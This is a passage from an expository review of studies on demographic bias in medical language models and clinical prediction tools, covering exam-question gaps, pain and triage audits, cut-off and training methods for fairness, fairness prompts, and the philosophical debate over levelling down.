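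GPT-4o named cisplatin for both men. It correctly answered that the drug cross-links DNA for the White patient, but for the Black patient it chose the way the drug damages the ear. The error looks more like distraction than a racial stereotype, and race was only one of at least five differences between the men.

The revisions enlarged the gap. Of the backgrounds that GPT-4.1 wrote for Black patients, 13.3% succeeded against GPT-4o Mini at the first attempt, and revision added another 11.4% and then 5.2%, so more than half of the successes came from rewriting the text to target the model's weaknesses. GPT-4o Mini's own gaps on the finished variants were 32 to 43 points. Yet *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* changed only the patient's gender or ethnicity and found no significant difference in GPT-4o Mini's accuracy.

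Giving the unfavourable backgrounds to White patients and the favourable ones to Black patients would separate the effect of race from that of the added text. If the gap reversed and stayed the same size, race itself would have contributed nothing. Xiao and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it, their gaps mainly measure how easily a misleading social history leads a model to a wrong answer. This still matters because real notes about poorer patients may contain more such details. A stronger model might have smaller gaps here because it should be better at ignoring irrelevant information.

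### Other comparisons of accuracy and stability

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran another experiment with added stereotypes. Its *MedQA* (2026) ranks 95 models by accuracy, with OpenAI's o1 first at 96.52%. For a smaller set of models, the company also had GPT-4o add racial stereotypes to 2,000 questions, with separate versions for Black, Hispanic, White, Asian and Indigenous patients. Only o1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did significantly worse with the stereotypes of every group. Similarly, in an earlier edition from January 2025, o1 Preview led on accuracy and was the only OpenAI model with significant results, while the smaller o1 Mini had none.

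In the statistical test Vals AI used, smaller falls in accuracy are significant for more accurate models, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. With 2,000 questions, a fall of about one percentage point is significant for a model at 96.5%, while a model at 72% would have to fall by about 2.3 points. Vals AI reports which falls were significant but not how large they were, so o1, the most accurate model, may have lost less accuracy than models that passed and was not necessarily the most biased.

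The comparison was also between questions with and without stereotypes, not between races. The stereotypes about White patients included requesting unnecessary tests out of anxiety, and o1 also did worse on questions containing those. A model that becomes less accurate for every group may have no accuracy gap between groups.

In the September 2026 study by Purkayastha and colleagues, the most accurate model was also the most stable. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the questions correctly and changed its answer in 16.0% of comparisons, against 20.3% for all six models. OpenBioLLM 8B, which did worst on both counts, is also a specialised medical model, so medical training does not explain the difference. (OpenBioLLM also did poorly on the bias tests in CLINIC.)

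Random guessing alone could produce such a pattern. If a model always answers 80% of questions correctly and picks at random among five options on the rest, it will score 84%, and 16% of its answers will change between any two attempts. These figures are close to MedGemma's, even though the model in this example does not respond to race or sex. A less accurate model guesses more often, so its answers change more often. Purkayastha and colleagues kept records of ten runs per question, so they could estimate how often each model's answers change when the question stays the same.

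Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a clean experiment because the program added descriptions even to questions without a patient, such as one about the statistics of an HIV study. They also used GPT-4o Mini, one of the six models tested, to look for signs of stereotyping in the models' explanations. It flagged 3,128, of which 1,932 fell into a broad category called "Other", and no clinician checked them. The counts of changed answers did not depend on these judgements.

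Small models can have small gaps as well. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka tested Mistral 7B on 4,659 exam items with simple changes to gender, race or age. Accuracy differed by less than four points between versions, and no difference was significant, although the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.7 points or more. This small 2023 model thus had smaller gaps on a simple test than GPT-4.1 had on FairMedQA. Test design seems to affect the size of the gap at least as much as model accuracy does.

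The top nine models in Vals AI's ranking scored within about half a point of one another, so a hospital could choose among them based on performance by patient group and lose almost no accuracy on the exam.

### Whether newer models have smaller gaps

Pain treatment offers the clearest comparison between older and newer models. Q-Pain, which introduced a set of pain cases written by clinicians, found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended significantly different treatment for patients of different races and genders. A later study gave 40 real hospital cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and found that neither race nor sex affected their pain ratings or opioid recommendations. In November 2026, Young and Matthews extended the test to many more models.

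The researchers ran two counterfactual tests. The first gave four open models six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a sickle cell crisis. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated the identity, while others only gave the patient a name associated with it. The distinction matters because developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and that care might not extend to names. The second test added 50 of the Q-Pain cases and covered 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

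In the first study, no difference between identities remained significant after correction for multiple tests, whether the prompt stated race or only implied it. In the second, none of 1,386 comparisons did. Young and Matthews also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result. All differences in pain ratings were within one point on a 0-to-10 scale, and in 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases they were within a quarter of a point.

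The results for opioids are less certain. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The few differences that remained significant under a looser correction, applied within each model, favoured Black patients. The researchers used a single prompt format. They drafted the first study's six cases with Claude's help, and no clinician reviewed them.

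The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than who the patient was. For the same White male reference patient, one configuration recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. A hospital that switched models because of an exam score could change pain treatment for every patient without noticing, since the exam does not measure how models prescribe.

These studies suggest that the gaps in pain treatment have shrunk since GPT-3, but not that greater accuracy is the reason. Over the same period, developers also began training models to be safer and to follow instructions. The researchers also used different cases and statistical methods, and none measured accuracy, because a pain rating has no correct answer to check it against.

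Newer models still show sizeable differences on some tasks. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that changing only the patient's gender changed the decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Some of those changes would have happened even if the gender had stayed the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when the researchers ran the same prompt again. The highest rates in the triage audit are well above that range.

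### Combining several answers

Instead of choosing one model, a developer can combine several answers and take a majority vote, as Medprompt does. If three models each have an error rate of *e* and make their mistakes independently, then

- error rate of the majority = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

The effect on the gap depends on how accurate the models were to begin with.

| Error of each model, group A and group B | Gap | Error of the majority, A and B | New gap |
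|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2.8% and 10.4% | 7.6 points |
| 25% and 35% | 10 points | 15.6% and 28.2% | 12.6 points |

Both groups benefit in each case, but the gap between them narrows when the models are good and widens when they are mediocre. If the models are wrong more than half the time for some group, voting raises that group's error rate, for example from 60% to 64.8%.

Voting can also amplify a bias that all the models share. Suppose five models independently classify borderline patients as urgent or not, and each classifies 50% of White patients and 55% of Black patients as urgent. The majority vote will classify 50% of the White patients and 59.3% of the Black patients as urgent, which widens the gap from five percentage points to about nine.

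These calculations are theoretical, and real models share many mistakes, which weakens both the benefits and the harms of combining them. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports a before-and-after comparison in which a majority vote over several answers improved both accuracy and the paper's measures of fairness.

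### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some medical systems let several copies of a model discuss a case before they decide. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion removes racial differences in triage. They took 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of one model, called agents, first judged the case separately. They then exchanged views over two rounds, and a final step turned their five decisions into one. The researchers compared four structures for the discussion:

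- every agent reads all the others
- the agents form a ring, and each reads its two neighbours
- the agents form a chain, and each reads only the one before it
- a central agent reads the other four and passes information between them

Triage levels run from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For each model, the table shows the results of a single agent and the largest average difference between the Black and White versions from any of the model's four teams. The third and fourth columns of figures show how often changing the patient's race changed the triage level, and which version was then rated more urgent.

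| Model | Average error, in levels | Exactly right | Level changed | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | Largest team gap, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.71 | 39% | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 0.79 | 40% | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 44% | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.064 |
| Llama | 1.01 | 35% | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 1.04 | 36% | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.069 |

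In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the versions with Black patients received more urgent triage on average. In 13 of the 20, this gap was at least as large in the team's decisions as it was before the same model's agents talked. Phi-4's gap held steady or grew under all four structures, while Mistral's did so only when every agent read all the others.

Discussion did not make most of the models much more accurate either. Mistral improved most, with its average error falling from 1.04 levels to between 0.92 and 0.97, and its gap also shrank more often than any other model's. This does not support the idea that teams lose fairness as they gain accuracy, though one model is weak evidence.

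Across these five models, the correlation between accuracy and the team gap depends on how accuracy is measured. Models with a smaller average error tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of 0.76 between error and gap. But the correlation between how often a model chose exactly the right level and its gap was only −0.10. Qwen3 chose the right level most often and had the second-largest gap. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with five models that would require a correlation of about 0.88 in either direction.

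The agreement of all 20 combinations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share the same 120 cases and each model appears four times. If each of the five models were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way one time in 16. The direction of the changes within each model is better evidence. Rerunning a prompt can change a triage level about as often as changing the race did here, but random changes should go both ways equally often. For Llama, 99 changes went one way and 11 the other. These counts still overstate the evidence somewhat, because they include 12 readings of each case. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error.

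### When equal accuracy hides unequal care

The models in the triage study were almost equally accurate for the two races. Each model's average error differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions, so an evaluation that reported only the accuracy gap would have shown almost no difference between the races.

This is possible because accuracy does not measure the direction of an error. For example, if 100 patients should all be at level 3, a model might put 80 of the White versions at level 3 and 20 at level 4, which is not urgent enough. It might put 80 of the Black versions at level 3, 16 at level 4 and four at level 2, which is too urgent. Both groups would have an accuracy of 80% and an average absolute error of 0.2 of a level, but the Black versions would receive triage that is 0.08 of a level more urgent on average. Wang and colleagues found an allocation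 disparity of about this size.

If a model tends to underestimate urgency, a push towards more urgent triage for one group can make the model slightly more accurate for that group. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened in four of their five models. But they could check accuracy on only 60 of the cases, so the finding of "almost equal" accuracy is imprecise.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide differences between patient groups. Benkirane and colleagues found persistent gender and ethnic biases in models whose accuracy appeared similar across groups, partly because the quality of the models' written explanations did not match their exam performance.

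The triage shifts were small. The largest gap in the study, 0.069 of a level, is equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 up by one level. The models' errors were at least ten times as large, so they posed a much greater risk to a patient of either race. But a consistent shift in favour of one race adds up across many patients, whereas ordinary errors partly cancel out. Over 10,000 patients, the largest gap would amount to about 690 one-level moves in the same direction, and when staff are busy, each patient who moves up makes others wait longer.

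The direction is the opposite of what many people would expect from the history of racial bias in medicine. It also differs from FairMedQA, where models answered more questions wrongly for Black patients. The two results can both be true of the same model, because one measures correct exam answers and the other measures recommended urgency. For triage, researchers can show the difference by reporting how often the model chose a level that was too urgent for each group, and how often it chose one that was not urgent enough.

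## Optimising for patient groups as well as the average

If optimising for average accuracy harms a patient group, optimising for a measure that separately includes that group's performance should help it. Developers can change the objective at any step. In reinforcement learning, EQPO clearly narrowed the F1 gap between groups in two of three models. Selecting system prompts by their performance on the worst-served wording changed the scores very little. Researchers have also tried this approach with decision cut-offs, training on hospital records and fairness instructions. A smaller gap does not prove that any of these methods worked, because the gap also shrinks when performance falls for the better-served group.

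### How one cut-off produces unequal errors

Many models give each patient a probability and flag those whose probability is above a cut-off the hospital chooses. Suppose a model sorts 2,000 patients from two groups into three levels of risk, and its probabilities are correct in both groups.

| Risk | Group A: patients | Group A: sick | Group B: patients | Group B: sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 700 | 70 |
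| 40% | 400 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |

When the probabilities are correct, a cut-off of 50% gives the highest accuracy in every group, because a flag is right more often than wrong only when the patient's risk is above 50%. At this cut-off, the model flags only the patients with an 80% risk. It finds 64% of the sick patients in group A (320 of 500) but 35% of those in group B (80 of 230). Its false positive rate is 16% in group A and 3% in group B. The model treats patients with the same risk identically, but a larger share of group B's sick patients have a low or medium risk and fall below the cut-off.

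The hospital could keep group A's cut-off and flag group B's patients at 40% or above. The model would then flag 70% of the sick patients in group B, with a false positive rate of 18%, so both rates would be close to group A's. Overall accuracy would fall from 78.5% to 76.5%. Nobody in group A would be affected, and group B would get 80 more correct flags and 120 more false alarms. Group B would benefit overall if missing a sick patient does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

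Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates can also apply a cut-off at random. If the model flagged a random 84% of group B's medium-risk patients, it would find 64% of the sick patients in each group, with almost equal false positive rates. But about 13 sick patients in group B would go unflagged only because their group would otherwise do better than group A.

*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the ethics of both techniques. With separate cut-offs, a patient with a 40% risk gets follow-up in one group but not in the other. Random cut-offs can lead to different care for two patients in the same group with the same risk.

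### Accurate and fair cut-offs for the same models

Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, changed the cut-offs of four small text classifiers from the BERT and Longformer families without retraining them. Because the models and patients stayed the same, comparing the results before and after the change comes close to isolating the effect of the choice of objective.

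The models had to decide whether a hospital note contained stigmatising language, such as a remark that doubts the patient's honesty, or the wrong pronouns. Of the 754 notes, 366 concerned gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity does not fit the conventional male/female binary. The researchers found stigmatising language in 62.3% of these notes and 25.5% of the others. They held back 151 notes for testing and compared three settings:

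- default: a cut-off of 50% for every note
- best accuracy: a pair of cut-offs, one for each patient group, that gave the highest accuracy on the training notes
- best fair: a pair that gave the smallest gap in false positive rates on the training notes while keeping performance high

The table shows the default results. False alarms are counted out of the notes without stigmatising language. MSTL-Longformer is Longformer with several extra stages of training.

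| Model | Accuracy | False alarms, gender-expansive patients | False alarms, other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 72.8% | 14 of 27 notes | 12 of 59 notes | 31.5 points |
| ClinicalBERT | 74.2% | 10 of 27 | 13 of 59 | 15.0 points |
| BERT | 77.5% | 14 of 27 | 5 of 59 | 43.4 points |
| MSTL-Longformer | 82.8% | 7 of 27 | 6 of 59 | 15.8 points |

Xue and colleagues report that the best-accuracy cut-offs raised accuracy but generally widened the gaps between the patient groups. The best-fair cut-offs narrowed the false positive gap in all four models but usually lowered accuracy, with larger drops for BERT and ClinicalBERT. Xue and colleagues describe this as the expected trade-off.

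For BERT, one can work out who gained, because only one set of counts fits the published percentages:

| BERT | Default | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 80.1% |
| Gender-expansive patients: stigmatising notes found | 37 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Gender-expansive patients: false alarms | 14 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| Other patients: stigmatising notes found | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Other patients: false alarms | 5 of 59 | 4 of 59 |
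| Gap in true positive rate | 17.2 points | 31.1 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 43.4 points | 45.1 points |

Optimising for accuracy widened both gaps (complaint a) but did not make the model worse for gender-expansive patients (complaint b). The model found four more of the stigmatising notes about them and raised no more false alarms. The false positive gap grew only because the model raised one fewer false alarm about other patients.

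For MSTL-Longformer, the best-fair cut-offs reduced the gap in false positive rates between gender-expansive and other patients from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, while the number of notes classified correctly changed by at most one. The only plausible counts are that false positives fell from seven to five for gender-expansive patients and rose from six to seven for other patients, so the worse-served group gained slightly more than the other group lost.

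Xue and colleagues also report that the gap in true positive rates fell from 7.2 points to almost zero, but this appears to be an error. At the default setting, the model found a smaller share of the stigmatising notes about gender-expansive patients than about other patients. Reducing false alarms for gender-expansive patients requires a stricter cut-off, which cannot raise that share. Since a looser cut-off for the other patients cannot lower theirs, the gap could only have stayed the same or grown.

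In a second analysis, the researchers did not count wrong pronouns as stigmatising. The best-fair cut-offs then reduced ClinicalBERT's false positive gap from 13.5 points to 2.0, which is consistent with false alarms falling from nine to five among 41 notes about gender-expansive patients. The stricter cut-off may also have missed more of the stigma in these patients' notes. Xue and colleagues focused on false alarms because they saw the model as a tool for auditing notes, where false alarms could single out one group's records. They also warn that missing severe stigma would defeat the tool's purpose.

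The researchers chose the cut-offs using the models' predictions on their training notes, so the cut-offs may work less well on new notes. To apply them, a hospital would also need to know which patients are gender-expansive, and this information is often wrong or missing in health records.

### Training for the worst-served group

The largest of these comparisons of training objectives is from 2022 and did not involve language models. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 Stanford patients, and deaths in two collections of intensive care records. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with four alternatives:

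- training a separate model for each patient group
- giving every group the same number of cases in each training batch
- choosing among trained models by worst-group performance
- Group DRO and several variants, which give more weight to poorly served groups during training

For most outcomes and patient groups, ordinary training on all the data was as good as or better than every alternative. No alternative consistently helped small groups, although at least one should have if ordinary training neglected those groups and another objective could fix this.

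There were small exceptions in predicting deaths at Stanford. Balanced batches reduced the average error in Black patients' predicted risks from 0.65 to about 0.3 percentage points. Choosing models by their worst-group performance raised the overall ranking score by 0.007, on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, but rarely improved the score for any particular group. When the groups were age bands, Group DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The simpler alternatives usually did better than Group DRO and needed less computing.

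This is evidence against the idea that training to minimise average loss is the main cause of poor performance for small groups. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data about those groups, or new information that makes their outcomes easier to predict. They used flexible models and large datasets, so a different objective might still help when the dataset is small or one group is extremely rare. They also considered race, sex and age separately, which could hide problems for groups such as older Black women.

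Some later results are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues cite FAST-CAD, a system for diagnosing stroke. It combines Group DRO with adversarial training, which removes demographic information from a model. FAST-CAD reduced gaps between groups by 62% and scored 0.912 on the same ranking scale. Because it used both methods together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Group DRO.

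#### One diabetes model and six splits of the data

Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, tested adversarial training on its own. They used records of 768 women of Pima heritage, a Native American people. Their small neural network has a shared layer that feeds two branches, one predicting diabetes and the other the patient's age group. Training works as follows:

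1. The diabetes branch and the shared layer learn to predict diabetes.
2. The age branch learns to predict the age group from the shared layer's output.
3. The program reverses the age branch's updates before they reach the shared layer, so the shared layer learns to make age harder to predict.

The shared layer therefore minimises

- diabetes loss − *λ* × age loss

where *λ* sets the strength of the debiasing. The researchers used 0.2 and compared the network with logistic regression, a simpler standard method. On their main test set of 154 patients, the two models found these diabetes cases:

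| Age | Logistic regression | Debiased network |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| 30–50 | 19 of 29 (65.5%) | 19 of 29 (65.5%) |
| Over 50 | 5 of 9 (55.6%) | 7 of 9 (77.8%) |
| Gap | 10.0 points | 21.5 points |

Performance improved for the oldest patients, but the gap between age groups more than doubled. Performance for the worst group hardly changed, because the youngest patients replaced the oldest as that group. These changes involve only three patients.

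The researchers then divided the data into training and test sets in five other ways. The debiased network had a smaller gap than logistic regression in three of these splits, a larger gap in another and the same gap in the fifth. The average gap was 32.8 points with logistic regression and 30.3 with the debiased network, but this difference was far smaller than the variation between splits (the standard deviation was about 27 points). In these splits, logistic regression found an average of 74% of cases among the over-50s and 45% among the under-30s. The group with the worst results in the main test was therefore usually not the worst-performing group in the other splits, so a developer who had tested only one split could have tried to improve the model for the wrong patients.

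Yata and colleagues note that some of the difference could come simply from using a neural network. Their tuning tests support this, because the network found about 65% of all cases with the debiasing switched off, the same share as the debiased network in the main results. They also chose *λ* using the test patients, which makes the results look better than they would on new patients.

#### Training a language model to ignore identity

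*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityGuard, an early attempt to build fairness into a language model's training. EquityGuard uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent a case almost the same way whether or not the text includes an irrelevant detail such as the patient's race. The researchers tested it on medical exam questions and on matching patients to clinical trials.

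The table compares Llama 3 8B without and with EquityGuard. For exam questions, lower error rates are better. For trial matching, the score measures how well the model ranks its top ten trials, and higher is better.

| Description added to the case | Exam questions: error rate | Trial matching: score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.0% → 20.3% | 68.8% → 70.6% |
| Asian | 22.1% → 19.5% | 72.6% → 70.5% |
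| Native American | 21.3% → 20.1% | 67.7% → 70.1% |
| Male | 21.6% → 19.6% | 71.1% → 70.0% |
| Low income | 18.4% → 12.7% | 81.3% → 89.8% |
| Unemployed | 18.5% → 18.8% | 83.4% → 87.4% |
| Disabled | 35.7% → 32.2% | 79.1% → 59.9% |
| LGBT+ | 26.7% → 22.1% | 57.4% → 65.6% |

On exam questions, EquityGuard improved accuracy for nearly every version of the case, so it did not merely lower accuracy for one group. In trial matching, the spread in scores across racial groups and sexes fell from 4.9 points to less than one, because the lowest scores rose and the highest fell.

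The results for disability and income are much less stable. EquityGuard lowered Llama's score for disabled patients by 19 points and widened the spread between the social categories from 26 points to 30. It also lowered the score of another model, Mistral, for low-income patients from 73.4% to 56.7%. Ji and colleagues conclude that EquityGuard promotes equitable results, but the original Llama model was better at finding trials for disabled patients.

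Training a model to ignore a disability may also be the wrong aim for trial matching, because a trial's entry rules can depend on what a patient is able to do.

### Fairness through prompts and examples

Telling a model to be fair takes less work than retraining it. In their December 2025 study of deaths in intensive care, Zhang and colleagues tested two instructions as well as their method of adding a similar past case. The first instruction told Qwen3-32B not to base its prediction on age, sex or ethnicity. The second also told it to reason step by step from the clinical evidence. The table shows the share of deaths the model missed in each group.

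| Patients | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Fairness instruction and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 24.2% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 27.2% |

The fairness instruction narrowed the gap between men and women from 8.3 points to about 7, and also narrowed the gap between the age groups. But the model missed more deaths in every group in the table and ranked patients by risk slightly less well (0.791, down from 0.806). A hospital that looked only at the gaps by sex and age would have counted the change as an improvement.

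Adding step-by-step reasoning reduced missed deaths in every group. The model also missed fewer deaths with step-by-step reasoning than with past cases. Among Black patients, for example, it missed 17.5% of deaths with step-by-step reasoning and 24.8% with past cases. However, past cases produced smaller gaps by sex and between White and Black patients, so choosing the method with the smaller gaps would have meant missing more deaths.

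This comparison may not be reliable because, as in past cases, the overall figure for step-by-step reasoning contradicts the group figures. The model reportedly missed 36.8% of all deaths, but only 24.2% of deaths among men and 20.7% among women. The overall and group figures agree for the ordinary prompt and the plain fairness instruction, so the harm from that instruction is better established.

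#### Four methods on non-medical tables

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* compared four methods for making predictions about men and women more equal. The main tasks were predicting a person's income, credit risk or public health insurance from a row of data. The four methods were:

- Optimised instruction: a model writes a sentence about fairness, sees how equal the resulting predictions are and tries again, for 100 rounds.
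- Soft prompt: training adjusts lists of numbers that the model reads like words, with a penalty for treating men and women differently.
- Chosen examples: the prompt includes similar people of the same sex, and the developer adjusts how many of them have the positive outcome.
- Self-correction: the model makes 40 predictions, compares the rates for men and women, and changes borderline predictions if the rates differ too much.

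The table shows results for predicting income from the 1994 US census, before and after applying each method. Demographic parity is measured as a ratio, where 1 means that the model predicts a high income at equal rates for women and men. If it predicts a high income for 23% of women and 35% of men, the ratio is 0.66. A similar ratio compares error rates between the sexes.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Error-rate ratio |
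|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised instruction, Mistral 7B | 83% → 81% | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Soft prompt, Mistral 7B | 83% → 75% | 0.36 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.62 |
| Chosen examples, Mistral 7B | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
| Self-correction, Claude Sonnet | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |

Greater equality lowered accuracy by two to eight points in these cases, but it did not always do so. On the health insurance task, an optimised instruction raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62% to 67%, and also raised the parity ratio from 0.73 to 0.96 and the error-rate ratio from 0.60 to 0.93. This supports the argument that searching will often turn up a fairer model that is at least as accurate.

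A model could also predict an outcome at equal rates across groups but make errors at unequal rates. On a newer income dataset, chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 without lowering its accuracy, but its error-rate ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

The parity ratios are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to find the prompts that best balanced parity and accuracy. The main results do not give separate accuracy figures for men and women, so they do not show which sex gained. Self-correction carries the greatest risk of levelling down, because it changes the least certain predictions until the rates match, whether or not the new predictions are right.

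### When equity instructions change the patient

An instruction to consider equity can lead a model to add information about the patient. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) tested 47 models on 500 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Each model answered every question unchanged and with each of three added sentences: an irrelevant instruction, a neutral one about good clinical reasoning, and one about equity.

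With the unchanged questions, 0.7% of the models' responses brought up demographic details that were not in the question. With the equity sentence added, 33.1% did, and the rate rose in all 47 models. The neutral sentence, which was about as long, had a far smaller effect, so the extra length was not the cause. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity sentence was worded.

About 91% of the additions were general statements about a population, and 68% were factually correct and left the answer unchanged. But in 2.4% of responses to the equity prompts, the added detail changed the answer, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, about a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid gland, when the prompt didn't include the equity sentence. With the sentence included, it discussed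 disease rates among Black and Hispanic women and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a different thyroid disease.

Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. If added details changed about 2.4% of answers from right to wrong, roughly 1.6% must have changed from wrong to right for other reasons, perhaps including chance. The loss was also small because so few additions concerned the individual patient. When a model invented a detail about the patient, it answered correctly 58% of the time, although those questions may already have been harder.

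Mardian and Liu did not measure whether the equity sentence made answers more equal between patient groups, so their results would not show such a benefit. Frontier commercial models added demographic details most often (49% of responses), and specialised medical models least often (19%). The researchers suggest that models treat the sentence as a request for such details, so models that follow instructions well may be more prone to the problem.

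### Whether levelling down can be justified

Several of these experiments narrowed a gap partly by making results worse for some patients. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that fairness research has not done the measurement and analysis needed to justify this in practice. Their criticism draws on a philosophical argument called the "Levelling Down Objection". In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin credits Derek Parfit with naming it in a 1991 lecture, and adds that critics of equality had long used it.

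The objection targets telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that this view seems to imply that restoring equality removes the badness of inequality, however it is done. In the earlier example, lowering the share of lung cancers found in White patients from 85% to 78%, to match the share found in Black patients, would on this view improve the result in one respect. Critics find that hard to accept because the change helps nobody and some people may die as a result.

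Temkin replies that there are good reasons to reject the intuitions behind the objection. He questions principles that judge an outcome only by how it affects people's welfare. If fairness is valuable in itself, an equal outcome can be better in that respect even if it benefits nobody.

Accepting this does not commit anyone to levelling down. Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. But he argues that the objection still severely limits how much weight inequality can have if its badness is measured as a fixed weight multiplied by the sum of the differences in welfare between every pair of people. In a population of 1,000, making the single best-off person worse off by one unit loses one unit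 of welfare but reduces 999 differences by one unit each. This counts as an improvement overall unless the weight is less than about one thousandth.

Another reply depends on why a particular inequality is bad. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that egalitarians need to explain the different ways inequality can be bad before they can say where equality matters. For example, if Black patients avoided screening because they knew the system worked better for White patients, equal performance might bring some of them back. Making the system worse for White patients would then help someone, so it would no longer be pure levelling down. But the hospital would need evidence of that benefit, and finding more cancers in Black patients would probably restore trust better.

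The same argument arose over COVID-19. Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, partly because they thought keeping everyone locked down would be wrong, as a case of levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) argues that egalitarians have sound answers to the levelling-down objection even in such a case.

Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a different principle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists three alternatives to equality. They give these results for the choice between finding 85% of White patients' cancers and 78% of Black patients', and finding 78% of both:

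- Maximin, which makes the worst-served group as well off as possible, has no preference, because the lowest figure is 78% either way. It needs a second rule to break the tie.
- Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off but still counts everyone's, prefers 85% and 78%.
- Sufficientarianism, which aims to bring everyone up to an adequate level, accepts both systems if 75% is adequate and neither if the minimum is 80%.

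The same work also proposes keeping equality as the goal but giving each group its own minimum, which prevents levelling down. If the minimum for White patients is the 85% they already have, the hospital cannot lower their rate to 78% and can reduce the gap only by finding more cancers in Black patients. But a minimum set at the current level also protects any advantage that a group gained unfairly.

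This protection is harder to defend when patients compete for the same resource. Missing a White patient's tumour in cancer screening does not help a Black patient, whereas moving one patient down the queue in a crowded emergency department moves another up. If a model overestimates how urgent one group's cases are, correcting the error lowers that group's priority but allows patients in the other group to be seen sooner.
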